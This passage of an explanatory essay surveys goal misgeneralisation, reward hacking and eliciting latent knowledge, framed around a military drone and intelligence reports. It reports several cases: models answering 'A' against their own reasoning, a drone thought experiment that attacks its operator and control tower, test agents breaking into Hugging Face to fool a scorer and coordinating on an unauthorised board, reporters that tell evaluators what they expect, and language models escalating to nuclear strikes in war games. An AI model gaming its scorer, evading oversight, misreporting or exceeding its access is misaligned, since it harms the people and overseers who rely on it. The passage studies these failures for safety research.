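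They prove that if a training procedure could produce any agent that is optimal in training, and the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, then the procedure could produce an agent that misgeneralises its goal. The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, and it establishes only that misgeneralisation is possible. Real training procedures favour some agents over others that do equally well in training. But in CoinRun the favoured agents pursued the wrong goal, and Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they repeated the training with different random numbers.

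The definition also assumes that agents behave optimally, which training doesn't ensure. In the maze where the cheese was sometimes a little way from the corner, the environment was no longer ambiguous, since going to the corner was no longer best. The agent went there anyway, because that worked well enough for training to stop correcting it. Removing the ambiguity is necessary to guarantee the intended behavior, but it isn't sufficient.

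Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the agent may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say about it. These predictions differ only when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. A vehicle detector could likewise learn to identify either army trucks or what the annotators would call army trucks. Friedl and colleagues use cases like these to prove that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee that an agent reports honestly.

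### Which goal wins

When training leaves several goals open, it would help to know in advance which one an agent will adopt. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, and most then learned to reach a second object in a further stage. The researchers then placed pairs of objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, testing each of 276 pairs 100 times. The pairs included a colour and shapes that no agent had seen in training.

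Nothing in the training required the agents to have consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects. To find out whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, with the chance of choosing A over B equal to

1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B)).

The scores, fitted on three quarters of the pairs, correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, where guessing would be right half the time. The agents' behaviour outside training therefore followed a fairly consistent order of preference, even though nobody had chosen that order.

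These agents relied more on shape than on colour, the opposite of the yellow gem result. The objects and mazes were different, so neither result is likely to hold for networks in general, and designers would have to measure their own system's preference.

Features of the first goal also kept their value after the second stage, even if the second goal didn't share them. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature became stronger and the agent learned much less about whatever was new in the second goal. Changing the order of the stages could significantly change the final preferences. Suppose a company trains a drone to approach green tanks and later retrains it on green army trucks. If the result carries over from coloured shapes in a maze, which is a very different setting, the drone would have a strong preference for green and a weak one for trucks. A buyer who knows only about the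 second stage would have no reason to expect this.

### Correct answers, always in the same place

Language models can also learn an unintended goal from entirely correct training data. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train ten small and medium-sized models on them. The correct answer was always option A in one version and randomly placed in the other. In the first version, only correct answers were rewarded, but a model could earn the reward either by solving the problem or by choosing A.

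On 135 new questions with the options in random order, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 67 percent right after ordinary training and chose A 33 percent of the time. After training with the answer always at A, it got 26 percent right, about what guessing would give, and chose A 99 percent of the time. The larger Qwen2.5 models stayed accurate, but Llama 3.1-8B, which is bigger than one of them, fell from 82 to 31 percent, so size alone evidently doesn't predict which goal a model learns. These models are all from 2024 and 2025, so the study doesn't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

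The paper's title calls this reward hacking, a common name for exploiting a flawed reward. By the scoring test, though, it is goal misgeneralisation, because the reward is given for choosing the correct option, and the models score badly on it as soon as the options change position.

In many cases the model could still do the arithmetic. Its written reasoning reached the correct number, but it then answered A anyway. For Qwen2.5-3B, this happened on 19 percent of the questions according to a check that looked for the correct number, and on 66 percent according to another language model that judged the reasoning. The two measures differ too much to give a precise rate, but both rose sharply from near zero.

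The habit of choosing A also spread to questions outside mathematics. On 50 exam questions from subjects such as biology and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 24 to 32 percent of the time after ordinary training and 72 to 80 percent after biased training. The researchers also gave it a single moral choice between a harmful option and honest work. It picked the harmful option in 84 percent of 50 attempts when that option was A, and never when it was B. This was only one prompt, but swapping the options shows that the answer depended on their position. A short round of further training on shuffled questions removed the habit in some models. Others improved on mathematics but kept choosing A in other subjects, so a test on mathematics alone would have missed the problem.

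### The robot that avoids laptops

In the games and the mathematics problems, people wrote the reward. Robots sometimes learn the reward by watching a person. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives an example in which someone shows a robot how to move a coffee cup and keeps it well away from a laptop. The person means that liquids should stay away from things that water would damage, but the robot may learn "avoid laptops". If so, it will carry a cup of tea over a camera, and take a detour round a laptop when it is holding a book.

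The ambiguity that Friedl and colleagues describe can arise one step earlier, in the demonstrations. If the officer steers the drone away from a few ambulances that all happen to be white vans, the demonstrations fit both "avoid ambulances" and "avoid white vans." A drone that learned the second rule would avoid a white van full of ammunition and approach an ambulance painted green.

GIFT calls the laptop case reward misspecification because the robot's reward doesn't express what the person wanted. But nobody wrote that reward; the robot learned it from demonstrations. If the demonstrations count as the objective, the objective was fine and the robot generalised badly from it. Which row of the table the case belongs in therefore depends on what one treats as the objective. The method also allows for a separate failure, in which the robot learns the right preference for the objects it has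 seen but gives arbitrary values to a new one.

Amin and colleagues try to fix both by putting the intention into words. A language model compares the person's demonstrations with movements the person didn't prefer, and writes a short description of the aim, such as keeping liquids away from water-sensitive electronics. When the robot meets a new object, a language model decides whether it plays the same part under that aim as an object from training. If so, the robot treats the new object as the familiar one and applies its existing reward. For example, after being shown how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, a robot might pack a scrubbing brush if it went by similar looks, a toothbrush if it went by similar words, and modelling clay if it went by the stated aim.

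In four simulated tasks with over 50 new objects, this method did consistently better than matching objects by appearance or name, and it also worked on a real robot arm. The description of the aim can still be wrong. A demonstration with a paintbrush fits both "pack art supplies" and "set aside painting supplies", but only the first includes the clay. The language model presumably picks the aim people usually have, so an officer with unusual intentions would get the usual interpretation. But the officer can read the description and object to it, which isn't possible with a list of weights.

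### The drone that "killed its operator"

The best-known story about a military AI's objective going wrong describes something that never happened. On 1 June 2023 the Guardian reported that an AI drone had "killed" its operator in a US Air Force simulation, citing Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. In his account, which Wood retells, the drone got points for destroying enemy air defences, but a human operator could forbid individual attacks. The drone attacked the operator and, when told not to, destroyed the control tower that let the operator stop it.

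An Air Force spokesperson said that no such simulation had taken place. Hamilton then said that he had been describing a thought experiment, and that nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

As a thought experiment, it illustrates specification failure well. Suppose there are ten radar sites worth one point each, and the operator forbids attacks on four. A drone that obeys earns six points, while a drone that first gets rid of the operator earns ten. The designers can add a large penalty for harming the operator, but the drone could then attack the tower to gain the same four points. Even if they penalized each such route, the drone would still have a reason to look for others, because every veto loses it a point. The designers could award a point for each veto the drone obeys, but then it would gain by proposing targets that the operator was sure to refuse.

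The story provides no evidence about how any actual system behaves, or how often such behaviour occurs, because no one trained a drone. The arithmetic shows which behaviour the score would favour, but not that training would produce it. For training to produce it, the simulator would have to let the drone attack its own side, and the drone would have to either try this often enough to learn that it raises its score or be able to work out the consequences by planning.

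Campaigners said that the case still showed the need for human control over weapons. Wood finds this somewhat beside the point, because the drone in the story was under human control. A fairer reading is that the drone could score more points by defeating the human veto. Wood mainly argues that such an incident in testing would be a reason to repair the system, since tests exist to find such faults, and that public outrage encourages developers to hide them. He also notes that armies want machines that find their own way around obstacles. One benchmark proposed at the US Army War College rewards a machine that departs from its orders to achieve a larger aim, and the points alone don't distinguish that from what the drone did in the story.

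Wood's case for testing is strong where the fault appears under test conditions, as it would with the drone that attacks its operator in a simulator. It is weaker for goal misgeneralisation, because the agent does well in every setting that resembles its training. Wood accepts that testing is never complete.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI first said, according to The Decoder, that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to the test. In August, METR (2026), a research nonprofit that OpenAI invited to investigate, concluded instead that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand the workings of the *scorer*, the program that automatically marked their answers.

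METR found that the agents had been looking for a general way to fool the scorer, which would help with any problem, while a stolen solution would help only with the problem it belongs to. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some of the problems were impossible to solve. "Solve the problem" and "get the scorer to record a solution" call for the same behaviour as long as the problem has a solution and the scorer can't be fooled. When the problem is impossible, only the second goal can still be achieved.

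METR reports that about 1,200 of these agents, which were meant to be isolated from each other, communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Some risked failing their own task by joining experiments to produce information for the rest, whereas the drone in Hamilton's story simply maximised its own score. If the agents shared an objective, it was closer to finding out how to beat the scoring than to passing their own tests.

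METR was right to write "seemed", because three people had to make sense of more than 70,000 messages and files in a short time and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They noticed no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but wrote that they were not confident they would have detected one.

The finding concerns the goal the agents pursued during the attack, not how they acquired it. The attack would be a specification failure if their training had rewarded any answer that a scorer accepted, including dishonest ones, and goal misgeneralisation if it had rewarded only real solutions. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated to determine the motives behind the behaviour and how training and the conditions of use produced them.

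## Whether a system can report what it detected

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on a model that had taken part in it, and could not be sure they would have noticed if it lied. An officer who doubts a detector's label has a milder version of the same problem. The obvious remedy is to ask the system what it detected, which the officer can do by typing a question if the detector is connected to a language model. EleutherAI's introduction to the subject, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describes some variation on "ask the model what it thinks" as the most common approach among researchers.

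A system can learn to answer correctly every question its trainers can check, without its answers depending on what it detected. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave this problem its name. *Latent* means hidden from the person who asks. Here, a model "knows" a fact only in the sense that its computation represents the fact and uses it to make predictions.

### The vault

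In their thought experiment, a building full of sensors and machinery protects a diamond. The controls are too complicated for a person to operate, so a computer runs them. One part of it, the *predictor*, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and computes the footage that would follow. People rate these predicted videos, a program learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted video the program rates highest.

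A plan that keeps thieves out gets a high rating, but so does a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, because the videos look the same. To predict the video correctly when there is a screen, the predictor has to take the screen into account, so its computation must represent the screen somewhere, although no viewer can see it. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them. A sophisticated enough plan could get around those too, and a vault that needs more and more sensors to guard against its own computer seems dangerous to them.

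They would rather attach a second output to the predictor, the *reporter*, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak program runs the vault and any tampering is so clumsy that viewers are sure what happened. They hope the reporter will still answer correctly when people can't tell what happened.

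Friedl and colleagues describe a drone in a similar position. It sends a person the data from its camera and its LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The person and the drone's software receive the same data, but the person can't interpret the cloud of laser points, so the software may have a much better estimate of an object's shape. On the officer's road, the camera image might show an army truck while the laser points show an inflatable decoy.

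### Two reporters with the same training score

Christiano and colleagues model both the predictor and the human viewer as *Bayes nets*, which are graphs whose arrows show which variables depend on which others. Each net assigns probabilities to the variables that nobody observes. The viewer's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have one variable for each point in space, recording what is there.

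A reporter can use the predictor's net in two ways. The *direct translator* searches the points for the diamond and converts its position into the viewer's terms. The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video from the net and computes what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
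|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy theft | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A theft behind a perfect screen | Diamond | No | Yes |

Only the first two rows can appear in the training data, because people can't label the last one correctly. The two reporters therefore receive the same penalty, as the 64 truck rules did. Training may still favor the simulator, because the labels came from human viewers and simulating a viewer is in a sense the correct way to produce them. If the viewers make even one mistake, the simulator reproduces it and scores better than the translator.

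### The impossibility result of June 2026

Christiano and colleagues expected significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either solving the problem or clearly understanding why it is hard. In 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved an impossibility result that helps explain the difficulty.

They draw the situation as a graph with separate nodes for chance events, the agent's decisions and the reward. In their main example, an agent receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Nobody measures sunshine, but it affects the measurements, so the agent may be able to infer it. Developers can't base the reward on sunshine because they don't observe it. In the general version, an evaluator looks at the available evidence and makes a best guess, *E*. The agent's answer, *D*, earns a reward of 1 if *D* = *E* and 0 otherwise. For the drone, the evaluator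 is the annotator who decides from the video whether a truck is real.

An answer *y* to a question about *Y* is *truthful* if *Y* = *y*. It is *honest* if

Pr_A(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr_A(*Y* = *ŷ* | *o*) for every possible value *ŷ*,

where *o* is what the agent observes and Pr_A is the probability according to the agent's own model of the world. A football referee who trusts linesmen with a 99 percent record is honest when he passes on one of their rare errors, but not truthful. If an evaluator always knew the truth, rewarding true answers would encourage honest ones, because an agent's best guess earns the most on average. The two theorems cover evaluators who don't always know.

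Labeling mistakes that follow a pattern can train a system to misreport what it detected. Suppose annotators label a certain decoy a real truck 90 percent of the time, although the laser data show that it is a decoy. Reporting "real truck" then gets an average reward of 0.9 and "decoy" gets 0.1, so any agent that maximizes its training reward will report a real truck even when its best guess is a decoy. Random mistakes don't have this effect. If annotators mislabel an unpredictable 5 percent of vehicles, the honest answer still gets an average reward of 0.95.

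The other theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes at all in training, but would make some under a condition that training left out. If the training method is indifferent between agents that are optimal in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator. The proof has four steps:

1. Take two objectives. One rewards the answer that is most probably true, and the other rewards the answer that the evaluator would give.
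2. In training the evaluator is always right, so both objectives reward the same answers. This is the ambiguity between goals that the drone's designers faced when every simulated truck stood at the bridge.
3. Under the condition that training left out, the evaluator errs, and the objectives reward different answers.
4. An agent that always pursues the evaluator's answer is therefore optimal in training and dishonest afterwards, and the training method has no grounds to reject it.

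The theorem doesn't give the probability of this outcome. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent if, *for all the developers know*, it could produce either agent. Even a method that produced an honest reporter every time would count as indifferent until someone could show why it did. So the result means that developers have no guarantee of an honest reporter, not that their reporters will be dishonest. The paper's abstract omits the indifference condition and states more broadly that feedback that depends only on behaviour can't provide certainty.

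### What the proof assumes

Developers have tried hardest to escape the assumption of indifference. A training penalty on complexity might favour a translator, which needs only conversions between terms, over a simulator, which needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the conversions can become more complicated as the predictor grows, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the penalty would favour the simulator once the predictor is large enough. Christiano and colleagues found a penalty on computing time more promising, since a translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. They could not rule out that this would work with a suitable dataset.

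In early 2022 their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for other ways to favour the translator. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and gives counterexamples to the main families, which cover about 90 percent of them. One proposal considers a thief who raises a screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. The translator gives similar answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe", which suggests penalising abrupt changes during training. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its facts as sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence is a tiny change in storage that represents a large change in the world, so the translator's answers change abruptly too.

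These counterexamples are hypothetical, and nobody measured them in a working system. The team rejects a method as soon as it can describe one plausible case where the method fails, because it wants a method that still works for systems far more capable than people. A rejected method might still work well enough on a vehicle detector.

The proof also assumes that the evaluator makes mistakes somewhere outside training. If annotators could correctly judge every condition the drone will meet, the two reporters would never differ. Only the theorem about patterned mistakes requires that the agent's answer affect nothing except its reward. A report that leads to a strike changes what the drone sees next, so that theorem doesn't strictly apply, although its arithmetic suggests the same incentive. The theorem also applies only to agents that are optimal in training, and real ones are not.

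Finally, Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the people share the same variables, and that each question refers clearly to one of them. This assumption makes it easier for the agent to be honest, so dropping it wouldn't make the training method work. In the example of the drone and the road, the assumption is false whenever there is an interpretation gap. The theorem therefore describes a difficulty that would remain even if the officer and the system had identical categories.

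The proof concerns rewards for behaviour, so it doesn't cover methods that inspect the network's internal computation. It also doesn't cover training in which evaluators learn the truth about every condition that matters.

### Checking the answer afterwards

Something that is at first only inferred can later be observed directly. Astronomers inferred Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846, one degree from its calculated position. Similarly, a patrol can check a drone's report about a parked truck by walking up to it, and the developers can then use what the patrol finds to reward the reporter on cases that would have fooled an annotator.

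Christiano and colleagues considered having a trusted person deliberately try to fool the other viewers and then label the video, knowing what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover, and the trusted person exploits number 9 while the viewers think only of numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates those viewers will get the case wrong, and training will correct it. Their counterexample is a reporter that simulates a better viewer who checks all hundred. It passes the training and fails only when tampering exploits something that no person understands.

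This worry is much more serious for a vault run by a superhuman computer than for a road. Enemy soldiers build the decoys on the road, and people on the officer's side can learn their tricks, build similar decoys and film them. Covering every decoy is harder, because each new one needs another staged example or patrol.

### Reading the internal state

Researchers can also examine the network's internal computations instead of its answers. To build a *probe*, they run the network on many inputs for which they know the truth, record the numbers it computes internally, and train a small classifier to predict the truth from those numbers. A linear probe bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the numbers.

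Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, tested this on models they had trained to give systematically wrong answers whenever "Bob" appeared in the question. The models' answers separated true statements from false ones much better when "Bob" was absent. The best probe closed 89 percent of that gap, and 75 percent of it on questions harder than those used to train the probe. The result on harder questions matters most because people can usually check only the easy ones. Because the researchers trained these errors in deliberately, the results are weaker evidence about a network that learned its annotators' mistakes from the labels.

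In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to detect deceptive answers from a large language model, such as attempts to conceal insider trading. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive answers. The team still considered this too weak to be a robust defence. One reason for caution is that if one answer in a thousand is deceptive, only about one flag in eleven will be correct.

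A probe also reports what a network detected, and it learns to do so from labels that people supply. If the network represents both "this is a real truck" and "a person would call this a real truck", a probe trained only on cases where the two agree could have learned to detect either. The probe's simplicity offers some protection, because a weighted sum can't simulate a person from scratch. But it can read a simulation that the network already computes, and language models learn a great deal about what people would say.

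Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests a way to detect tampering without labelled examples of it. Developers would use footage without tampering to find the normal reason why the camera shows a diamond, then test whether the same reason explains each new picture. In the experiment with "Bob", one method of this kind separated untruthful behaviour from normal behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95, where guessing would score 0.5. On a road, such a test could mistake snow for tampering, since snow can also change the reason why the detector recognises a truck.

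### Asking a model about its own concepts

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose holding a longer conversation with a model instead of asking it a single question. The model would keep track of what the user understands and adapt its explanations, as a good teacher does. They cite earlier work that taught chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person. They also describe adding a word to a language model's vocabulary for one of the model's own concepts, such as "machine good" for what the model counts as a good answer, so that people can use the word in conversation with it.

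Kim and colleagues give only hypothetical examples of the full method and report no measurements of it. Measuring it would be difficult because the user's replies are part of the method, so two users would have different conversations. The researchers also concede that the method is less suitable for safety-critical uses if the model might deceive. A model that tracks what its user believes has what a human simulator needs, so its explanations could become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Kim and colleagues suggest changing parts of the network while the model explains itself, much as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery, and looking for contradictions between the explanation and the effect of the change.

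### Unreported, untranslatable and missing concepts

When the officer asks whether a vehicle is a military truck and gets a wrong answer, the system may represent the right answer but not report it. Or it may use a concept that the officer has no word for, or have no concept of a military truck. Each of these causes needs a different remedy.

In the mathematics experiment, the model that worked out the correct number and then answered A clearly failed to report something it had detected. So did the models that went wrong at the name "Bob". Probes and later checks can help in these cases because there is information to recover.

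Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, give a test for whether a translation between a model's terms and a person's works. Let *m* be the model, *h* the person's own reasoning and τ the translation. The translation should satisfy

τ(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(τ(*x*))

for every input *x*, so that running the model and translating its result gives the same answer as translating the input and reasoning it out oneself. Agreement on the training examples doesn't guarantee this for new ones, and there are far too many possible inputs to check them all. Barbiero and colleagues show that the test becomes manageable if a small set of concepts carries everything relevant to the answer, and if each translated term applies to the same objects as the original. "Red" can become "rubrum", for example, but not "unum".

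Sometimes no existing word correctly translates a system's category. Suppose a detector has learned a category for vehicles that keep a fixed distance from the one in front, which includes army trucks, the vans that travel with them and wedding processions. Both "military truck" and "civilian vehicle" would be wrong translations. Christiano and colleagues call this an *ontology mismatch*. They worry most about messy versions, in which the model's internal categories don't match any concept a person would recognise. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* also lists severe mismatches among the things that make the problem especially hard. Friedl and colleagues set the matter aside in their proof, but they ask what an honest answer would be if the question refers to nothing in the system's model of the world. The officer's best option in such cases is to learn the new category,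 perhaps with a new word for it. The frustration measure described earlier might at least indicate that a word is missing.

It takes some care to tell whether a system lacks a concept or has it but doesn't report it. A probe may fail because it is too simple to find the concept, or it may find information that the network never uses. But some cases are clear in advance. The requisitioned van looks and moves as it did before, so the video contains no sign of the requisition for a probe or question to bring out, and the officer has to learn of it from a written report.

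## Language models as readers of intelligence reports

The written report about the requisitioned van might read, "A shopkeeper told us that soldiers have probably taken one of the bakery's vans." Hundreds of reports like this can arrive in a night, along with intercepted calls and messages. A language model can summarise them, rank them by urgency and recommend what to do next. Armies have begun to use such models, and Anthropic's Claude has been part of the US military's Maven system.

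Unlike a detector, a language model can work without a list of categories that its developers fixed in advance. If the officer asks for "vehicles the army is using", the model uses the wording of the question and the reports to infer which vehicles qualify. This is an advantage with the van, because the officer can explain in ordinary words what counts as military. But a van that soldiers borrowed for an afternoon might qualify under one wording and not under another, and the officer has no list of categories to check.

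### Words for odds

The officer also needs to know how certain the report's claim is, and the only clue is the word "probably". Words like this are the clearest case of an interpretation gap in text, because researchers can ask people and models what probability each word stands for.

In 1951, a US intelligence estimate described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia as "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), an article for his CIA colleagues, that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. A senior reader at the State Department had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the board members who had approved the wording what probability they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

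He responded with a chart that gave a probability range for each of five expressions, and later added synonyms. The table compares some of his ranges with the median answers from a much later survey of 123 people, which *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reproduces.

| Expression | Kent's range | Survey median |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95% |
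| Probable | 63–87% | 70% |
| About even | 40–60% | 50% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20% |
| Improbable | 20–40% | 10% |

Kent kept "possible" off the chart. He wanted analysts to use it only for things whose odds they could not estimate, since any horse in a race of ten could possibly win, including one with three legs. Some colleagues laughed at the chart and others thought it gave language a false precision, so he gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. Wark's survey of usage in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, another CIA article, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions.

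Language models learned words such as "likely" from text by people who disagreed about what they mean. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of eleven such expressions, and compared the averages with a synthesis of twenty older studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people and matched them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave higher numbers for most of the others. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 and the models' to about 96, which is about five points higher per word.

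This can mislead in both directions. When a model writes that an attack is "unlikely", the officer will tend to read a lower probability than the model assigns to the word. When the model reads "unlikely" in an analyst's report, it will tend to assume a higher probability than the analyst meant. A five-point error matters little when choosing which road to film, but it matters a great deal when the true probability of a missile launch is 3 percent.

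The models and people differed most on "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37. The human average is misleading because people split into two groups, one that puts the word near zero and another that puts it near fifty. The models' answer is close to the second group's. Kent's rule gives "possible" no number, so an analyst who follows it belongs to neither group.

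Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked separately what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Four smaller models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering "50" every time. Software that has one model draft text and another read it could add an error like this at each step.

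Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers more consistent but did not remove the upward shift. It sometimes caused new mistakes. In one run, gpt-oss-20b rated "almost certain" at 1 percent because it had estimated how likely someone was to type the question.

These tests used words on their own, but an intelligence report attaches them to a claim. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem and colleagues, which found that models gave the same word a higher number when they treated the claim as true, and that this effect was much larger in models than in people. Suppose an analyst with a source inside a ministry writes that an attack is unlikely, but what the model learned in training suggests that one is coming. The model may then interpret "unlikely" as a higher probability than the analyst intended. The officer needs the analyst's conclusion, but would get it mixed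 with the model's own estimate.

A language model may also interpret an expression of uncertainty differently in another language. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found mostly small differences between English and Chinese prompts. But GPT-4's median probability estimate for "we doubt" differed by 40 percentage points between the two languages, and GPT-3.5's by 65. Both models are old, and part of the difference may come from the translation, because the Chinese phrase may not imply the same probability as the English one.

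### What a summary does to evidence

Kent's article opens with a briefing about an airfield in an unnamed country, "the Blanks". The briefer says that the runway is 10,000 feet long, that the airfield is almost certainly military, and that the Blanks may possibly extend it. Aerial photographs show the runway's length, the military use is a judgement from strong evidence, and the extension is close to a guess. A one-line summary might read, "The Blanks have a military airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which they may extend." This could all be true, but the reader can no longer tell that somebody inferred the military use.

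Researchers who evaluate summaries look for such errors. The checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes items on whether a summary omits words such as "may" and "appears to", attributes one named source's claim to a broader consensus, or presents a hypothesis as established fact.

The best-measured rates come from medicine. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summaries of 100 medical articles with existing professional summaries. It counted generalised conclusions, such as "the drug reduces pain" instead of "the drug reduced pain in the patients studied". The odds that a model's summary contained one were 6.72 times the odds for the original article and 4.85 times the odds for the human summary. These are ratios of odds, not probabilities, so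 if 20 percent of the human summaries had contained such a conclusion, the second ratio would mean that about 55 percent of the models' summaries did. The human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect, so shortening a text doesn't in itself require this error.

An intercepted phone call is more like the spoken material in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) than like a medical article. The paper studied summaries of Japanese YouTube videos and found that compression tended to remove conversational hedges such as "I think" and "sort of", though how much depended on the set-up. Formal expressions of uncertainty increased in some cases, but by less than the conversational ones fell. A speaker who sounds hesitant on a recording could therefore seem fairly sure in the summary.

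One explanation is that training rewards decisive answers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier findings that models favour being helpful and decisive over expressing doubt. Asking a model how sure it is may not help, since in one of the reviewed studies models reported an average confidence of 94 percent regardless of the quality of their explanations.

None of these studies measured how often a summary merges two sources into one. The opposite error, presenting one source as two, is just as serious. If the shopkeeper tells both a patrol and a journalist about the van, two reports result, and a summary that says "several reports indicate" makes one witness's account sound corroborated. To preserve information about sources, attaché reports in Kent's day carried codes such as A-2 or C-3, which graded the source and the information separately, but the codes help the officer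 only if the summary keeps them.

Ranking can make the loss of caveats worse. If a model orders reports by how urgent they sound, it is likely to put "army using bakery vans" above "a shopkeeper thinks soldiers may have taken a van", and the officer would first see the reports that had lost their caveats.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have studied the recommendations language models make by letting them direct countries in invented crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of a model each play a nation for fourteen simulated days. Each day a nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack, and another language model described the consequences. They tested five models in three starting situations and ran each combination ten times.

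All five models escalated early on, even when the game began without a conflict, and none became significantly more peaceful over the two weeks. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the actions taken by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and about 7 percent for a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback. That version once justified a strike by writing "We have it! Let's use it."

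The team's escalation score itself reflects a value judgement. A nuclear strike counts 60 points and an act of posturing 4, so fifteen acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear strike. In the game without an initial conflict, GPT-4 scored 9.78 and Llama-2-Chat 4.44, although only Llama-2-Chat had used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 scored higher because it took many more actions worth a few points each.

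The models are now three years old, but Xu and colleagues obtained similar results in 2025 with twelve newer ones, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) found far more nuclear use with more capable models. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against each other and against themselves, as leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from thirty options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for the battlefield rather than for destroying cities. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent.

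All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme step, and a rule simulating accidents escalated its choice to the top of the scale. The figure for tactical weapons may also include accidents.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from the effect of the story.

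The rules also favoured escalation. The side that chose the harsher action gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but victory still depended on territory, so a concession was usually a bad move. Payne concludes that the taboo on nuclear weapons did not restrain the models. Another reading is that they pursued the game's objective, and that this objective left out most of what makes people avoid nuclear war.

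Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, deliberately built that conflict into the test. A model advises the only country with nuclear weapons in the last round of a game, and its instructions are to win. A launch guarantees victory, and the opponent cannot retaliate. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt raised the launch rate to 93 percent, while adding an instruction to reason in Japanese instead gave 37 percent.

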